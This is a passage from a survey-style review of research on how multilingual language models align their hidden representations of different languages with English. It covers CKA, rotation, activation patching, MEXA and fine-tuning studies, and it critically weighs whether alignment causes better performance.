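Zhou and colleagues ran parallel sentences through the models for nine languages and computed CKA for all 36 pairs. Rotations don't affect CKA, so it can compare separately trained models. At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 on FLORES-200, against 0.17 when they shuffled one side so that the sentences no longer matched. Five models of about a billion parameters, built by different research groups, gave a similar result (0.71 against 0.18).

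CKA doesn't supply a map from one model to the other, so the researchers looked for the best rotation. If the rows of $X$ are the English model's hidden states and the rows of $Y$ are the German model's hidden states for the translations, the rotation is

$$W^\star=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\|XW-Y\|^2$$

The constraint $W^\top W=I$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so all distances and angles within English stay the same. $W$ was fitted on about 4,000 sentence pairs per language pair and tested on others. The rotation raised retrieval accuracy from 0.2% to 88.7%. A general linear map and a small neural network brought the two clouds closer together on average but reached only about 81%, probably because they distorted the angles that retrieval depends on.

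A rotation could match sentences without being useful to the model, so Zhou and colleagues also tried activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They gave the English model "The capital of France is", rotated the hidden state at "France", and used it to replace the country's hidden state in a German prompt about a different country, from a chosen layer to the last. The rotated state made "Paris" more likely in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own hidden state for the new country and about half for random vectors. Across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated English states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases.

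The paper overstates this result by describing it as flipping the prediction. A case counted as a success if the new capital became more probable at all, so the model may often still have preferred the old one. The German model could also have known the capital of France already, in which case the patch only had to indicate the country. Still, the researchers fitted the rotation on whole sentences and it worked on single words in the middle of a prompt, which is hard to explain unless the two models organise content in similar ways.

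So joint training isn't needed to give languages a similar structure, which seems to come from the languages themselves and the world they describe. Joint training adds the common coordinates that a multilingual model needs, so that its languages share an orientation as well as a structure. In the patching test, unrotated English states did worse than random vectors, presumably because they corresponded to different content in the German model's coordinates.

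This may also explain why multilingual models need so little text that connects languages. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained from scratch on ordinary web text with models trained on the same text without its bilingual documents, which made up 2% of it. Removing them cut translation quality by 56% on BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference translation, but cross-lingual question answering and general reasoning hardly changed. This suggests that bilingual documents mostly teach translation, though the study measured only what the models could do, not their hidden states.

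The shared space takes some training to form. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) followed three multilingual models through pretraining and found that their representations started out language-specific and gradually merged. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) patched concepts averaged over several languages into saved versions of EuroLLM, a multilingual model, and found a shared space early in pretraining. Both results can be true if languages start to share a space early and keep moving closer within it.

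### Amount of data and relatedness

Goldfish models come in versions trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 MB of text, which makes it possible to vary the amount of data. The average CKA between languages rose at every step. The two larger versions have 125 million parameters and the two smaller ones 39 million, so the step from 10 to 100 MB mixes data with model size, but the other two steps don't. More data evidently makes separately trained models more alike. (It also makes them better at their language, which complicates any attempt to credit closeness for good performance.)

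More closely related languages also had more similar representations. CKA was 0.82 for English and German but only 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Across the 36 pairs, CKA correlated more strongly with a measure of how much two languages' syntax differs (−0.64) than with how well the models predicted text (−0.43). Shared tokens can't explain the similarity between related languages, because no two Goldfish models share a vocabulary. Distant languages were still similar, with English and Swahili reaching a CKA of 0.82 at the middle layer, far above the shuffled baseline of 0.24.

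A language's share of a multilingual model's training data may matter as well as the amount. Harrasse and colleagues trained four versions of their 12-layer model in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, with French, German, Arabic and Chinese dividing the rest equally. In every version, the middle layers had the most multilingual features, but the overlap between the other languages' features and the English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the English share grew.

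The data share therefore seems to affect which language the shared space is centred on more than whether a shared space exists. But the experiment didn't test shares as small as those of most low-resource languages. Even in the most English-heavy version, Arabic made up 2.5% of the data, nearly twenty times the share that Chinese had in Llama 2.

### Script and tokenization

Script and tokenization determine whether two languages share any input embeddings. English and Spanish can share the token "animal", while English and Thai share little besides numerals and punctuation. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) trained bilingual models on six language pairs, varying the amount or kind of vocabulary overlap across four settings while holding segmentation and token frequencies fixed. When tested on inference and question answering in a language they hadn't been trained to do the task in, models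 with any overlap outperformed those with none, and more overlap generally helped more. Overlap also helped the embeddings capture relationships in meaning between the two languages.

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) proposes a reason for this. If two languages share many tokens, the model has more difficulty telling which one it is reading, so language identity takes up less of the hidden state and facts learned in one language are easier to use in the other. As evidence, it reports that vocabulary overlap predicts how consistently models answer factual questions across languages, and that Indonesian, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, transfers better with English than other Asian languages do. These are correlations, so the controlled bilingual models are better evidence that overlap helps, although they don't show why.

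Shared tokens can't be essential, since the Goldfish models became similar without any. They probably help a joint model find common coordinates by serving as fixed points.

The tokenizer can also make a model weaker in a language by splitting that language's words. Harrasse and colleagues gave their models a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of all five languages, but it still broke many Arabic words into small fragments. The layers up to layer 3 reassembled the words, which left fewer layers for processing their meaning. They attribute part of the models' weakness in Arabic to this, but they didn't train the same model with a different tokenizer, so the size of the effect is unknown.

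One way to avoid the tokenizer is to show the model pictures of text. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained encoders that read small image patches and learn to fill in the missing ones. Each language the models had never seen was still closest to the training language that shared its script. Those pairs usually belonged to the same family as well, so the result can't separate the effect of shared script from that of similar grammar and vocabulary.

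### What a second language does to English

Sharing could also affect the dominant language. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. The 40 decoder models trained for the study had 310 million parameters each and the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Some learned only English, while others also learned one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German.

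The researchers first rotated one model to match the other as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then compared the models on 1,000 other English words and phrases, such as "wedding dress", using 50 contrasts, such as white and red. For each contrast, they drew a line between the two end words in each model and measured where each word or phrase fell along it. The disagreement $D$ is the average difference between the positions in the two models.

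Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random values, so the quantity of interest is the excess over that:

$$\Delta=D(\text{English-only},\ \text{bilingual})-\text{average }D(\text{English-only},\ \text{English-only})$$

A bilingual model might differ because it was trained on less English, for longer or on different English documents. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore matched either the amount of English or the total amount of training, and tested each setup with both the same English documents and different ones.

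| What the two models have in common | Disagreement between English-only models | Median excess for bilingual models | Excess as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English, same documents | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English, different documents | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training, same documents | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training, different documents | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages in four settings) and had appeared by training step 500. It was largest in the middle layers, even though the researchers fitted a new rotation at each layer, and averaged only 0.014 in the token embeddings. Different languages could also shift the same concept in opposite directions. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that two models can embed English words similarly but represent English concepts differently in deeper layers, and that the added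 language causes part of this difference.

The second language appears to have a real but small effect, adding far less disagreement than already exists between two English-only models. The contrast between the embeddings and the deeper layers also shrinks when the added disagreement is measured against that baseline. English-only models disagree about twenty times more in the deeper hidden states than in the embeddings, and the second language added an average of about 11% to the baseline in the embeddings and 14% in the hidden states. On another measure, which compares each concept's nearest neighbours, the added disagreement was smaller in the hidden states than in the embeddings. So any two models differ most in the deeper layers, whatever languages they learned.

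The experiment also estimates ordinary disagreement from only three pairs of English-only models, and it has one run for each bilingual model. The change isn't specifically cultural, since words for ordinary physical things, such as body parts, moved at least as much. Languages share the most in the middle layers, so it would make sense for them to influence each other there, but the experiment doesn't identify the mechanism.

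### The curse of multilinguality

When a model of fixed size learns more languages, its performance often drops. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. The usual explanation is that each language gets less of the model's capacity.

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, show that the vectors themselves have plenty of room. They ask for a space with strong alignment, in which every language has the same pattern of similarities between concepts and no two words share exactly the same point. Their solution resembles the idea of a language part plus a meaning part. Each concept $c$ has a vector $z_c$ of length 1, each language $\ell$ has a vector $u_\ell$ of length 1 in a separate set of dimensions, and the word for $c$ in language $\ell$ is the two joined together and rescaled:

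$$x_{c,\ell}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(z_c,\,u_\ell)$$

The cosine between two words is then the average of the cosine between their concepts and the cosine between their languages. If different concepts never have a cosine above 0.9 and two languages have a cosine of 0.95, a word and its translation have a cosine of (1 + 0.95)/2 = 0.975, while two different words in one language have a cosine of at most (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95. Each word is therefore closer to its translation than to any other word, and its language can still be identified from its representation.

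The remaining problem is to fit enough language vectors into a few dimensions without any two being too close together or too far apart. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues prove that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly all those in the world. They place 7,000 points at random and show that the chance of at least one pair breaking the limits is at most 0.82, which is below 1, so at least one arrangement must work.

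Hämmerl and colleagues raised the concern that strong alignment might require a model to give up information about individual languages. The proof shows that the geometry doesn't require this. But it assumes that all languages have the same concepts, related in the same way, and it doesn't show that training would find an arrangement that combines strong alignment with that information.

Adding languages did not in itself weaken alignment in the small models that Bafna and colleagues trained, which were four-layer encoders that learned up to 100 languages. Alignment and the structure within each language got worse when the researchers split a fixed amount of text evenly among more languages, but held steady or improved when each language kept its 50 million tokens as others joined. This suggests that the decline came from too little data per language rather than too little space in the model.

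But even in a set-up without the curse, the differences between translations were spread over as many as half of the model's dimensions, and the directions for language overlapped heavily with those for meaning. That figure probably overstates how many dimensions language identity takes up, because it comes from the differences between individual sentences and their translations, which include whatever is peculiar to each pair as well as the constant offset.

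The results from pixel models are less encouraging. Kesen and colleagues trained versions with 4, 8 and 16 languages, giving each language the same amount of text in every version. Performance in the original four languages (English, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian) was nevertheless lower on all five benchmarks in the 16-language model than in the 4-language model. The researchers also measured how often a sentence was closer to its translation than to another sentence in the translation's language, after subtracting each language's mean. At the last layer, this happened less often as the number of languages grew. Adding four languages in new scripts weakened alignment slightly more than adding four in the Latin alphabet, but reduced performance by about the same amount.

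A larger 16-language model, with 307 million parameters instead of 86 million, scored higher than the 4-language model on every benchmark. It also had better alignment in the intermediate layers, though not in the last one.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether capacity matters because they mean different things by it. The proof is about how many numbers each vector contains. A model also needs parameters to turn each language's words and grammar into the right vectors, and that takes far more than 30 numbers per language. A model could therefore run out of parameters while its hidden states still have room. However, Kesen and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

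### Fine-tuning on one language

After pretraining, training usually continues on a narrower set of texts, often mostly in one language. Wilie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on grade-school maths problems, separately in each of ten languages, and tracked the Interlingual Local Overlap score, which measures how thoroughly languages mix. In Llama, the score dropped from about the fourth layer onwards and did not recover. In Gemma, the drop began around the sixth layer.

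When the fine-tuning was repeated with the first 12 layers, the token embeddings and the output matrix frozen, the overlap score stayed close to its original level throughout the model. The table shows how accurately Llama solved problems in five languages after fine-tuning in English.

| Language of the test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with frozen layers |
|---|---|---|---|
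| English | 17.6% | 43.2% | 46.8% |
| Chinese | 8.8% | 24.4% | 26.4% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 14.4% | 24.0% |
| Swahili | 7.2% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| Bengali | 11.6% | 6.4% | 20.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning in English made the model worse in Bengali and slightly worse in Swahili, but fine-tuning with frozen layers improved it in both. Ordinary fine-tuning in Thai did even more harm, lowering the model's Bengali score to 1.6%, and freezing layers again prevented the damage.

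Wilie and colleagues take this as evidence that preserving alignment preserves transfer. But freezing layers also preserves other things, including any information the early layers hold about Bengali words, so the experiment can't show that alignment was responsible. They also chose the number of frozen layers, out of four options, that gave the best overall improvement.

Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared the features before and after. The late layers' features changed most, and the first layer's hardly changed. This may still be compatible with the earlier overlap result, because Harrasse and colleagues measured how much each layer's features changed, while the overlap score measures whether languages still mix. A modest change in an early layer could pull languages apart in every layer after it.

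Freezing layers also lowers accuracy in the training language. When trained on Swahili problems, Llama solved 30.8% of the Swahili test problems after ordinary fine-tuning but only 22.8% with frozen layers. In Japanese, the figures were 32.8% and 27.2%. Some of the layers that keep languages together seem to be ones a model has to change to improve in a language it knows poorly.

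## Do models perform better in languages closer to English?

Models tend to score higher in languages whose hidden states closely match those of English. Researchers have found this in encoders and in most large families of open decoders. Within a single language, the link between this alignment and correct answers is much weaker. Very little of the evidence separates the effect of alignment from the effect of training on more text in a language.

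### Forecasting accuracy from translated sentences

The pattern predates chat models. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) used CKA to compare multilingual BERT's representations of English with those of 17 other languages. It found that their similarity was strongly related to how much performance a model lost when it moved from its training language to another. *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* reports that, in encoders, strong alignment predicts transfer better than weak alignment does.

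Kargaran and colleagues ran the broadest test for decoders. For nine Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo models, they computed MEXA, the share of sentences that are mutual nearest neighbours with their translations. They compared each language's score with the model's accuracy on Belebele in 116 languages, and on machine-translated versions of MMLU in 33 languages and ARC, a test of school science, in 31. The Pearson correlation between the two averaged 0.90, where 1 means a perfect rising linear relationship.

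Belebele's passages come from FLORES-200, one of the two collections of parallel text used to compute the MEXA scores, but this overlap doesn't seem to inflate the result much. FLORES-200 scores correlated more strongly with MMLU (0.95) and ARC (0.94) than with Belebele (0.90), and scores from Bible verses still correlated with Belebele at 0.85. Raw cosine correlated less strongly with Belebele accuracy than MEXA did (0.77 against 0.93 in Gemma 1, and 0.65 against 0.84 in Llama 1), probably because the cosine between unrelated sentences varies so much from language to language.

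A MEXA score can also be turned into a rough forecast. A model can't carry over knowledge it lacks in English, so Kargaran and colleagues multiply the score by the model's English accuracy. All three tests have four options, so a model that understands nothing should still get a quarter of the questions right. The ideal line is therefore

$$\text{accuracy}=0.25+0.75\times\text{MEXA}\times\text{English accuracy}$$

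Llama 3.1 8B scores 88% on the English version of Belebele, so it should score about 58% in a language with a MEXA score of 0.5. The lines fitted to its results were somewhat flatter than predicted, with slopes between 0.57 and 0.68.

A model's accuracy in other languages depends on its English accuracy as well as its alignment, and good alignment helps little when the model is weak in English. Mistral and Gemma 1 score about the same on English Belebele (84% and 85%), but Mistral has lower MEXA alignment scores and averages 45% in the other languages, against 56% for Gemma 1. Llama 2 is better aligned than OLMo but scores lower outside English (30% against 36%), because it gets only 48% of the English questions right, while OLMo gets 77%.

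The correlation of 0.90 also depends on which languages are in the sample. Kargaran and colleagues point out that tests covering about ten mostly high-resource languages couldn't support their claim, since MEXA would be high for all of them. So the correlation mostly reflects the difference between languages a model handles well and languages it can barely handle. It is weaker evidence that MEXA could rank languages such as Italian and Portuguese against each other.

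More recent models show the same relationship with more variation. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 ways of scoring alignment with English, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 with 12 to 14 billion parameters. Across 44 languages, the best score for each model had a correlation of between 0.70 and 0.97 with Belebele accuracy. Choosing the best of 27 scores after seeing the results inflates these correlations. No single method was best in every case, though average neuron-wise correlation was best most often, and scores based only on the tokenizer did considerably worse. The alignment scores and the test again came from the same kind of text, which Al Ali and colleagues say may also inflate the correlations. *From Neurons to Semantics*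 (2025) reports that a score based on neurons correlates highly with results on multilingual benchmarks.

To study transfer after fine-tuning, Liu and Niehues measured retrieval accuracy in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, then fine-tuned the models to fill slots in five high-resource languages and tested them in 25 others. In both models, languages with higher retrieval accuracy before fine-tuning tended to score higher afterwards. The correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.01), and Liu and Niehues took them as a reason to try raising alignment during fine-tuning.

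### Translation between two other languages

If alignment with English matters because the model works through English, it should matter even for a task with no English in it, such as translating from Arabic to Italian. Al Ali and colleagues tested this on all pairs of their 44 languages. They first had to find a measure of quality that they could compare between target languages. The usual one counts matching strings of characters, and gives Chinese low scores simply because each Chinese character carries more information. They used the model's own probabilities instead:

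$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

This measure compares the probability the model assigns to the translation $y$ with and without the source sentence $x$. For a fixed target language, it agreed well with character matching in the base models and less well in the instruction-tuned ones.

They then looked for the weighted average of three alignment scores (source with English, English with target, and source with target) that best predicted quality. The best weight for the source-target score was zero or close to it, except for a set of seven pairs of mutually intelligible languages, where it was 84% to 88%.

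Al Ali and colleagues read this as evidence that models use English as a pivot. I think a simpler explanation fits about as well. A model has to know both Arabic and Italian to translate between them, and alignment with English may just be a good measure of how well it knows each one. In their Qwen3 results, a language's alignment with English and its average alignment with the other languages correlated at more than 0.8 under most of the scoring methods. When predictors overlap this much, a weight of zero means that the direct score adds no information beyond the other predictors, which doesn't show whether the model translates through English.

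### Adjusting for other properties of a language

Languages that are well aligned with English also tend to have more text online, more familiar scripts and more similar grammar. Uppadhyay and colleagues tried to separate these factors. They took the scores of seven open models, from 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages, and split the benchmarks into "understanding" (mostly multiple-choice knowledge tests) and "reasoning" (maths and common sense). For each group they fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates many related effects together and pulls the poorly measured ones towards the average. In its basic form, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $t$ in language $\ell$ is

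$$\text{score}=\text{average}+b_t+g_m+a_\ell+\text{noise}$$

where $b_t$ is the effect of the benchmark, $g_m$ that of the model and $a_\ell$ that of the language. The quantity of interest is $\sigma_a$, the typical size of the language effect. It was 0.078 for understanding and 0.088 for reasoning, so a typical language sits 8 or 9 accuracy points above or below the average once model and benchmark are accounted for.

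Next they added facts about each language: its script, its family, its distance from English in syntax, sound and geography, and its resource class, a five-step scale of how much text and data exist. The unexplained language effect shrank to 0.035 for understanding and 0.021 for reasoning. The share of the cross-language gap explained is

$$R^2=1-\left(\frac{\sigma_a\text{ with the features}}{\sigma_a\text{ without them}}\right)^2$$

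which came to 79% for understanding and 92% for reasoning, with 90% intervals of 57% to 93% and 73% to 99%.

Uppadhyay and colleagues computed the 79% and 92% before adding similarity to English, although they list it among the explanatory features when they discuss the result. These percentages show that one can predict most of the gap without looking inside a model.

In the next step, they added the two predictors that depend on the model as well as the language: fertility, the number of tokens per word, and the CKA between a language's hidden states and the English ones at the middle layer. This similarity to English then became the strongest predictor. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 6.5 more accuracy points on understanding and 9.4 on reasoning. It was also the only continuous predictor that was credibly positive in every group of tasks, meaning that the 90%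 interval for its effect lay entirely above zero. In a separate analysis of translation and summarisation, the corresponding increase was 5.3 points, but that analysis covered only twelve languages, all from India's two largest language families or close to them.

With similarity to English included in the statistical model, resource class had a credibly positive effect only on reasoning. Adding similarity reduced the effect of resource class from 3.8 points to 2.2 on understanding and from 5.7 to 3.7 on reasoning. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute this to overlap in the variation the two predictors explain. The overlap could arise because more data improves alignment, which then improves accuracy. Or similarity to English could be a finer measure of how much a particular model learned about a language. Hindi has the same resource class for every model, although Sarvam, one of the developers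 in the sample, focuses on Indian languages and surely trains on more Hindi than most. Similarity can reflect that difference, so it could predict accuracy better than resource class without itself improving accuracy.

The regression can't distinguish between these explanations, because the amount of training text per language is not public for most of these models. Uppadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficients are correlational, but they call alignment with English the most robust "lever" for closing the gap, which implies a causal effect that their evidence doesn't establish.

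### Examples in one language, questions in another

In-context learning is another kind of transfer, in which the model must follow the pattern of a few solved examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave six models of up to 4 billion parameters four examples in one language and a question in another. They did this for seven tasks and up to 18 languages, in every combination. The benchmarks are translations of each other, so the examples had the same content in every language.

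English was the worst language for the examples in about 16% of cases, and the language of the question was the best in only about 24%. The tasks covered between 7 and 18 languages, so if the language of the examples made no difference, any particular language would be the best, or the worst, roughly 9% of the time. English was therefore the worst about twice as often as expected by chance. The question's own language was the best nearly three times as often as expected by chance, so matching the examples to the question isn't a bad rule, though it usually doesn't pick the best language.

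Philippy and colleagues also report that the languages in which models do best tend to be the worst source languages, with a correlation of −0.93. Much of this comes from their scoring method, which averages the results a source language produces in all the other languages. English's average therefore excludes the English questions, which are the easiest, while Telugu's includes them. If the language of the examples had no effect and every task covered the same languages, the correlation would be exactly −1.

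Grammatical and other linguistic similarity between the two languages hardly predicted the scores. The similarity of their last-layer hidden states, measured by CKA, predicted the scores substantially better, though the size of the improvement depended on the task and the model. Philippy and colleagues conclude that in-context learning relies more on how similarly the model represents the languages than on how similar the languages themselves are.

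I put less weight on this result than they do. CKA is symmetric, so it gives the same value for Thai examples with an English question as for English examples with a Thai question, even though models score far better on English questions than on Telugu or Bengali ones. A high CKA therefore probably marks pairs in which the model handles the question's language well, and the result may largely restate the MEXA correlation. It doesn't show which language to write the examples in. Alignment also failed to predict whether a model would answer in the wrong language, a common failure in open-ended tasks (every correlation was below 0.3).

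### Questions within one language

Ravisankar and colleagues controlled for differences between languages by comparing questions within each language. On Belebele, Llama 3.1 8B answered 723 of the 900 questions correctly in English. In Italian, it got 575 of those right and 148 wrong. If alignment helps, the 575 questions should be better aligned between Italian and English than the 148.

They checked this with three measures: DALI, the stricter version of DALI, and MEXA computed on the questions' own texts. DALI tests whether each answer option is closer to its own translation than to those of the other options. For each measure, they compared the two groups at the layer where the most questions were aligned. They used seven languages on Belebele, two on a story-completion test and two on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect. These eleven combinations gave 33 comparisons across the three measures.

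The questions answered correctly in both languages were better aligned in 30 of the 33 cases. The difference was statistically significant in eight, four on Belebele and four on the story test. The pattern was similar in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 and in Aya 23 8B.

The 30 out of 33 is weaker evidence than it appears because the 33 tests are not independent. The three measures are computed from the same model's hidden states for the same questions, and the seven Belebele languages share one set of 900 questions. However, 33 one-sided tests at the 5% level should produce only one or two significant results by chance, and there were 8. The association therefore looks real but usually too small to detect with a few hundred questions.

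Comparing questions within a language keeps the amount of training text in that language fixed, unlike comparisons between languages. Requiring a correct English answer also removes questions that are too hard for the model in any language. Poor translation could still explain the result, because it would make the Italian hidden states differ from the English ones and also make the question harder to answer. An Italian word that the model has seldom seen would have the same two effects.

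### Why the correlation doesn't show a cause

The most obvious common cause of better performance and closer alignment with English is the amount of training text. A model trained on more Swahili text gets better at answering questions in Swahili, and its Swahili hidden states also become more similar to its English ones. Even the Goldfish models, each trained on a single language, became more alike as well as better at their languages when they had more text. Performance and alignment would therefore predict each other well across languages, whether or not alignment helps a model answer questions.

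Alignment and accuracy can also be strongly correlated across languages even if, within each language, the model does only slightly better on aligned questions than on others. Suppose that 95% of Spanish questions are aligned with their English versions and the model gets 75% of all Spanish questions right, while in Thai 60% are aligned and 55% are right. A line through these two points predicts that aligning every Thai question would raise Thai accuracy by 23 points. But suppose that within Thai the model gets 56% of the aligned questions right and 53.5% of the others. Then aligning every question would add at most one point, and only if alignment causes the difference between the two groups.

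What each study compared and adjusted for therefore matters more than the size of its correlation.

| Study | What it compares | What it controls for | Amount of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargaran and colleagues | Languages within a model | Source of the parallel text; English accuracy, for forecasts | Not controlled |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Languages and language pairs within a model | No English in most prompts; a second source of text for translation | Not controlled |
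| Liu and Niehues | Languages after the same fine-tuning | Task and fine-tuning data | Not controlled |
| Uppadhyay and colleagues | Combinations of model, benchmark and language | Model, benchmark, script, family, distance from English, fertility | Five-step resource class only |
| Philippy and colleagues | Pairs of languages within a model | Content of the examples | Not controlled when testing alignment |
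| Ravisankar and colleagues | Questions within a language | Language; correct answer in English | Fixed |

A better test is to change alignment while keeping the training text the same, and see whether transfer changes too. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) did this by training 39 models with a billion parameters each and varying only the tokenizer. Some models learned one language and others learned English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had 64,000 entries, covering 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages. Tokenizers that covered fewer languages had more entries for each and split words into fewer pieces.

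Better tokenizers raised alignment considerably in the first half of the network. For English and German, MEXA first reached 0.90 at layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. The models with better tokenizers also predicted text more accurately, so their higher overall quality could explain some of the gain. Von Rad and colleagues compared 80 saved versions of the models while adjusting for quality, and about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained.

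To measure transfer, they asked how much better a model predicts French, for example, if it has also learned English:

$$\text{transfer}=\frac{L_{\text{French only}}-L_{\text{French and English}}}{L_{\text{French only}}}$$

$L$ is the model's error in predicting French text after the same amount of training on French, measured per byte so that different tokenizers can be compared. Averaged over the four languages, transfer from English ranged from −0.2% to −0.7%, with no significant difference between tokenizers. With every tokenizer, French gained the most from English, German was about neutral, and Arabic and Chinese lost slightly. These differences between languages stayed the same while alignment rose within each pair.

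This is the clearest evidence that alignment and transfer don't always go together, but the experiment tested transfer only by predicting web text, which depends heavily on grammar and common words that English can't teach a model about Arabic. Knowledge of facts may behave differently. Von Rad and colleagues disabled the 100 neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language, and compared the damage to the same fact in the other language with the damage from disabling that language's own top 100. Better tokenizers generally raised this ratio, from 0.10 to 0.33 in Arabic and from 0.34 to 0.56 in French, though Chinese showed little change. A higher ratio doesn't always mean more damage across languages, since in German that damage fell but the damage from disabling German's own neurons fell further. Still, the two languages in a model generally came to share a larger proportion of the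 neurons behind a fact, and a test of factual questions might have found some transfer that the prediction error missed. The researchers trained each configuration only once. All five languages are also high-resource, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in languages like Swahili, which have the most to gain.

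## Does a mismatch with English cause wrong answers?

One way to test whether a mismatch with English causes wrong answers is to replace the hidden states of, say, an Italian question with English ones while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. This corrects many wrong answers. But the replacement changes more than the hidden states' closeness to English, so a corrected answer doesn't by itself show that the mismatch caused the error.

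### Activation patching step by step

The method is activation patching, which Zhou and colleagues used to move hidden states between separately trained models. Usually both runs come from the same model:

1. Run the model on one prompt, the source, and save the hidden state of one token at layer $\ell$.
2. Run the model on another prompt, the target. At layer $\ell$, overwrite the hidden state of a chosen token with the saved one:

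$$h^{(\ell)}_{i}(\text{target})\leftarrow h^{(\ell)}_{j}(\text{source})$$

3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with that of the unpatched target run.
4. Repeat the procedure at every layer.

Everything else in the target run up to that layer stays the same, so any change in the output must come from the copied vector. But the method doesn't show which part of the vector caused the change. A hidden state near the end of a prompt may contain the topic, the output language, the expected format and the answer itself, and the patch copies all of them at once. Researchers therefore also run control patches, in which the copied vector shares only some of these properties.

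In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether Llama 2 7B represents a concept separately from the language that expresses it. In their example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the last token's hidden state from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. The most probable output depended on which layer they patched.

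| Patched layer | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The model therefore selects the output language before it selects the word. It could represent language and concept independently, or it might store "German" and "book" as a single unit and use a separate procedure to translate between each pair of languages.

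To tell these apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for "book" over five prompts with different input and output languages. If each hidden state is a concept part plus a language part, the average keeps the concept intact:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}h_i=z_{\text{concept}}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\text{language }i}$$

If concept and language are entangled, the model shouldn't be able to use an average across language pairs. The researchers patched this average in at the last token of the French word, from a chosen layer onwards, because the end of the prompt gets the concept from that token. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability, higher than when the patch came from a single language pair. Averaging over different example words with the languages held fixed produced no such gain. The averaged patch also helped in five other models, including Llama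 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

Some of this gain may not be better translation. In *When Meanings Meet*, native speakers checked the outputs of a similar experiment on EuroLLM. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" without the patch. With the patch, it chose "attorney", which matched the answer key. Most other languages have separate words for the two, so the average contains only one sense. The patch also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English instead of translating it as "tower". The patch would not work without some shared representation, so the main conclusion stands for the words tested, which were common nouns or simple concepts. Neither study tested words without a ready equivalent in other languages.

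### English hidden states in Italian questions

Ravisankar and colleagues found that questions a model answers correctly tend to be better aligned with English. They then used patching to test whether misalignment causes the wrong answers. Their main example is the 148 Belebele questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian. For each question, they copied one hidden state from the English run into the Italian run and counted the answer as corrected if the right letter then scored higher than the other three.

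The passages have different lengths in the two languages, so most tokens have no exact counterpart. But every prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, so Ravisankar and colleagues patched only the last token or the one before it.

Patching the last token had little effect up to layer 15. The share of corrected answers then rose sharply and reached nearly 100% at the final layer. That final figure doesn't measure alignment, because the model computes its prediction directly from the last token's final hidden state. Replacing that state with the English one reproduces the English output, which was correct for every question in the sample. A patch a few layers earlier has almost the same effect, because the English run has largely determined the answer by then.

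Patching the second-to-last token in late layers fails because that token affects the prediction only through the last token's attention to it, and by then the last token has already received the relevant information. Patching the second-to-last token worked from layer 14 and became much less effective after about layer 25, so the middle layers are the informative ones.

Even there, an English hidden state might contain only the correct answer letter. As a control, Ravisankar and colleagues patched in the hidden state of an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. At layer 14, patching the second-to-last token with the hidden state from the matching English question corrected 102 of 148 Italian answers (68.9%). This was 41.2 percentage points more than the control, so the control corrected about 27.7%, or 41 answers.

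Ravisankar and colleagues describe the 41.2% as answers that only the matching question could correct. The figure is the difference between two rates, so the true share is at least that high. But the control's results suggest that about two in five corrections needed nothing specific to the question. The pattern was similar in the six other languages they tested on Belebele. In French, the model was also more confident in its corrected answers after a matching patch than after a control patch.

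Patching the middle layers did not correct every failure. For the Hindi story about Caroline, the medical student, patching worked only at the last token of layer 30, where the English run had nearly finished computing its answer.

### What the patch brings with it

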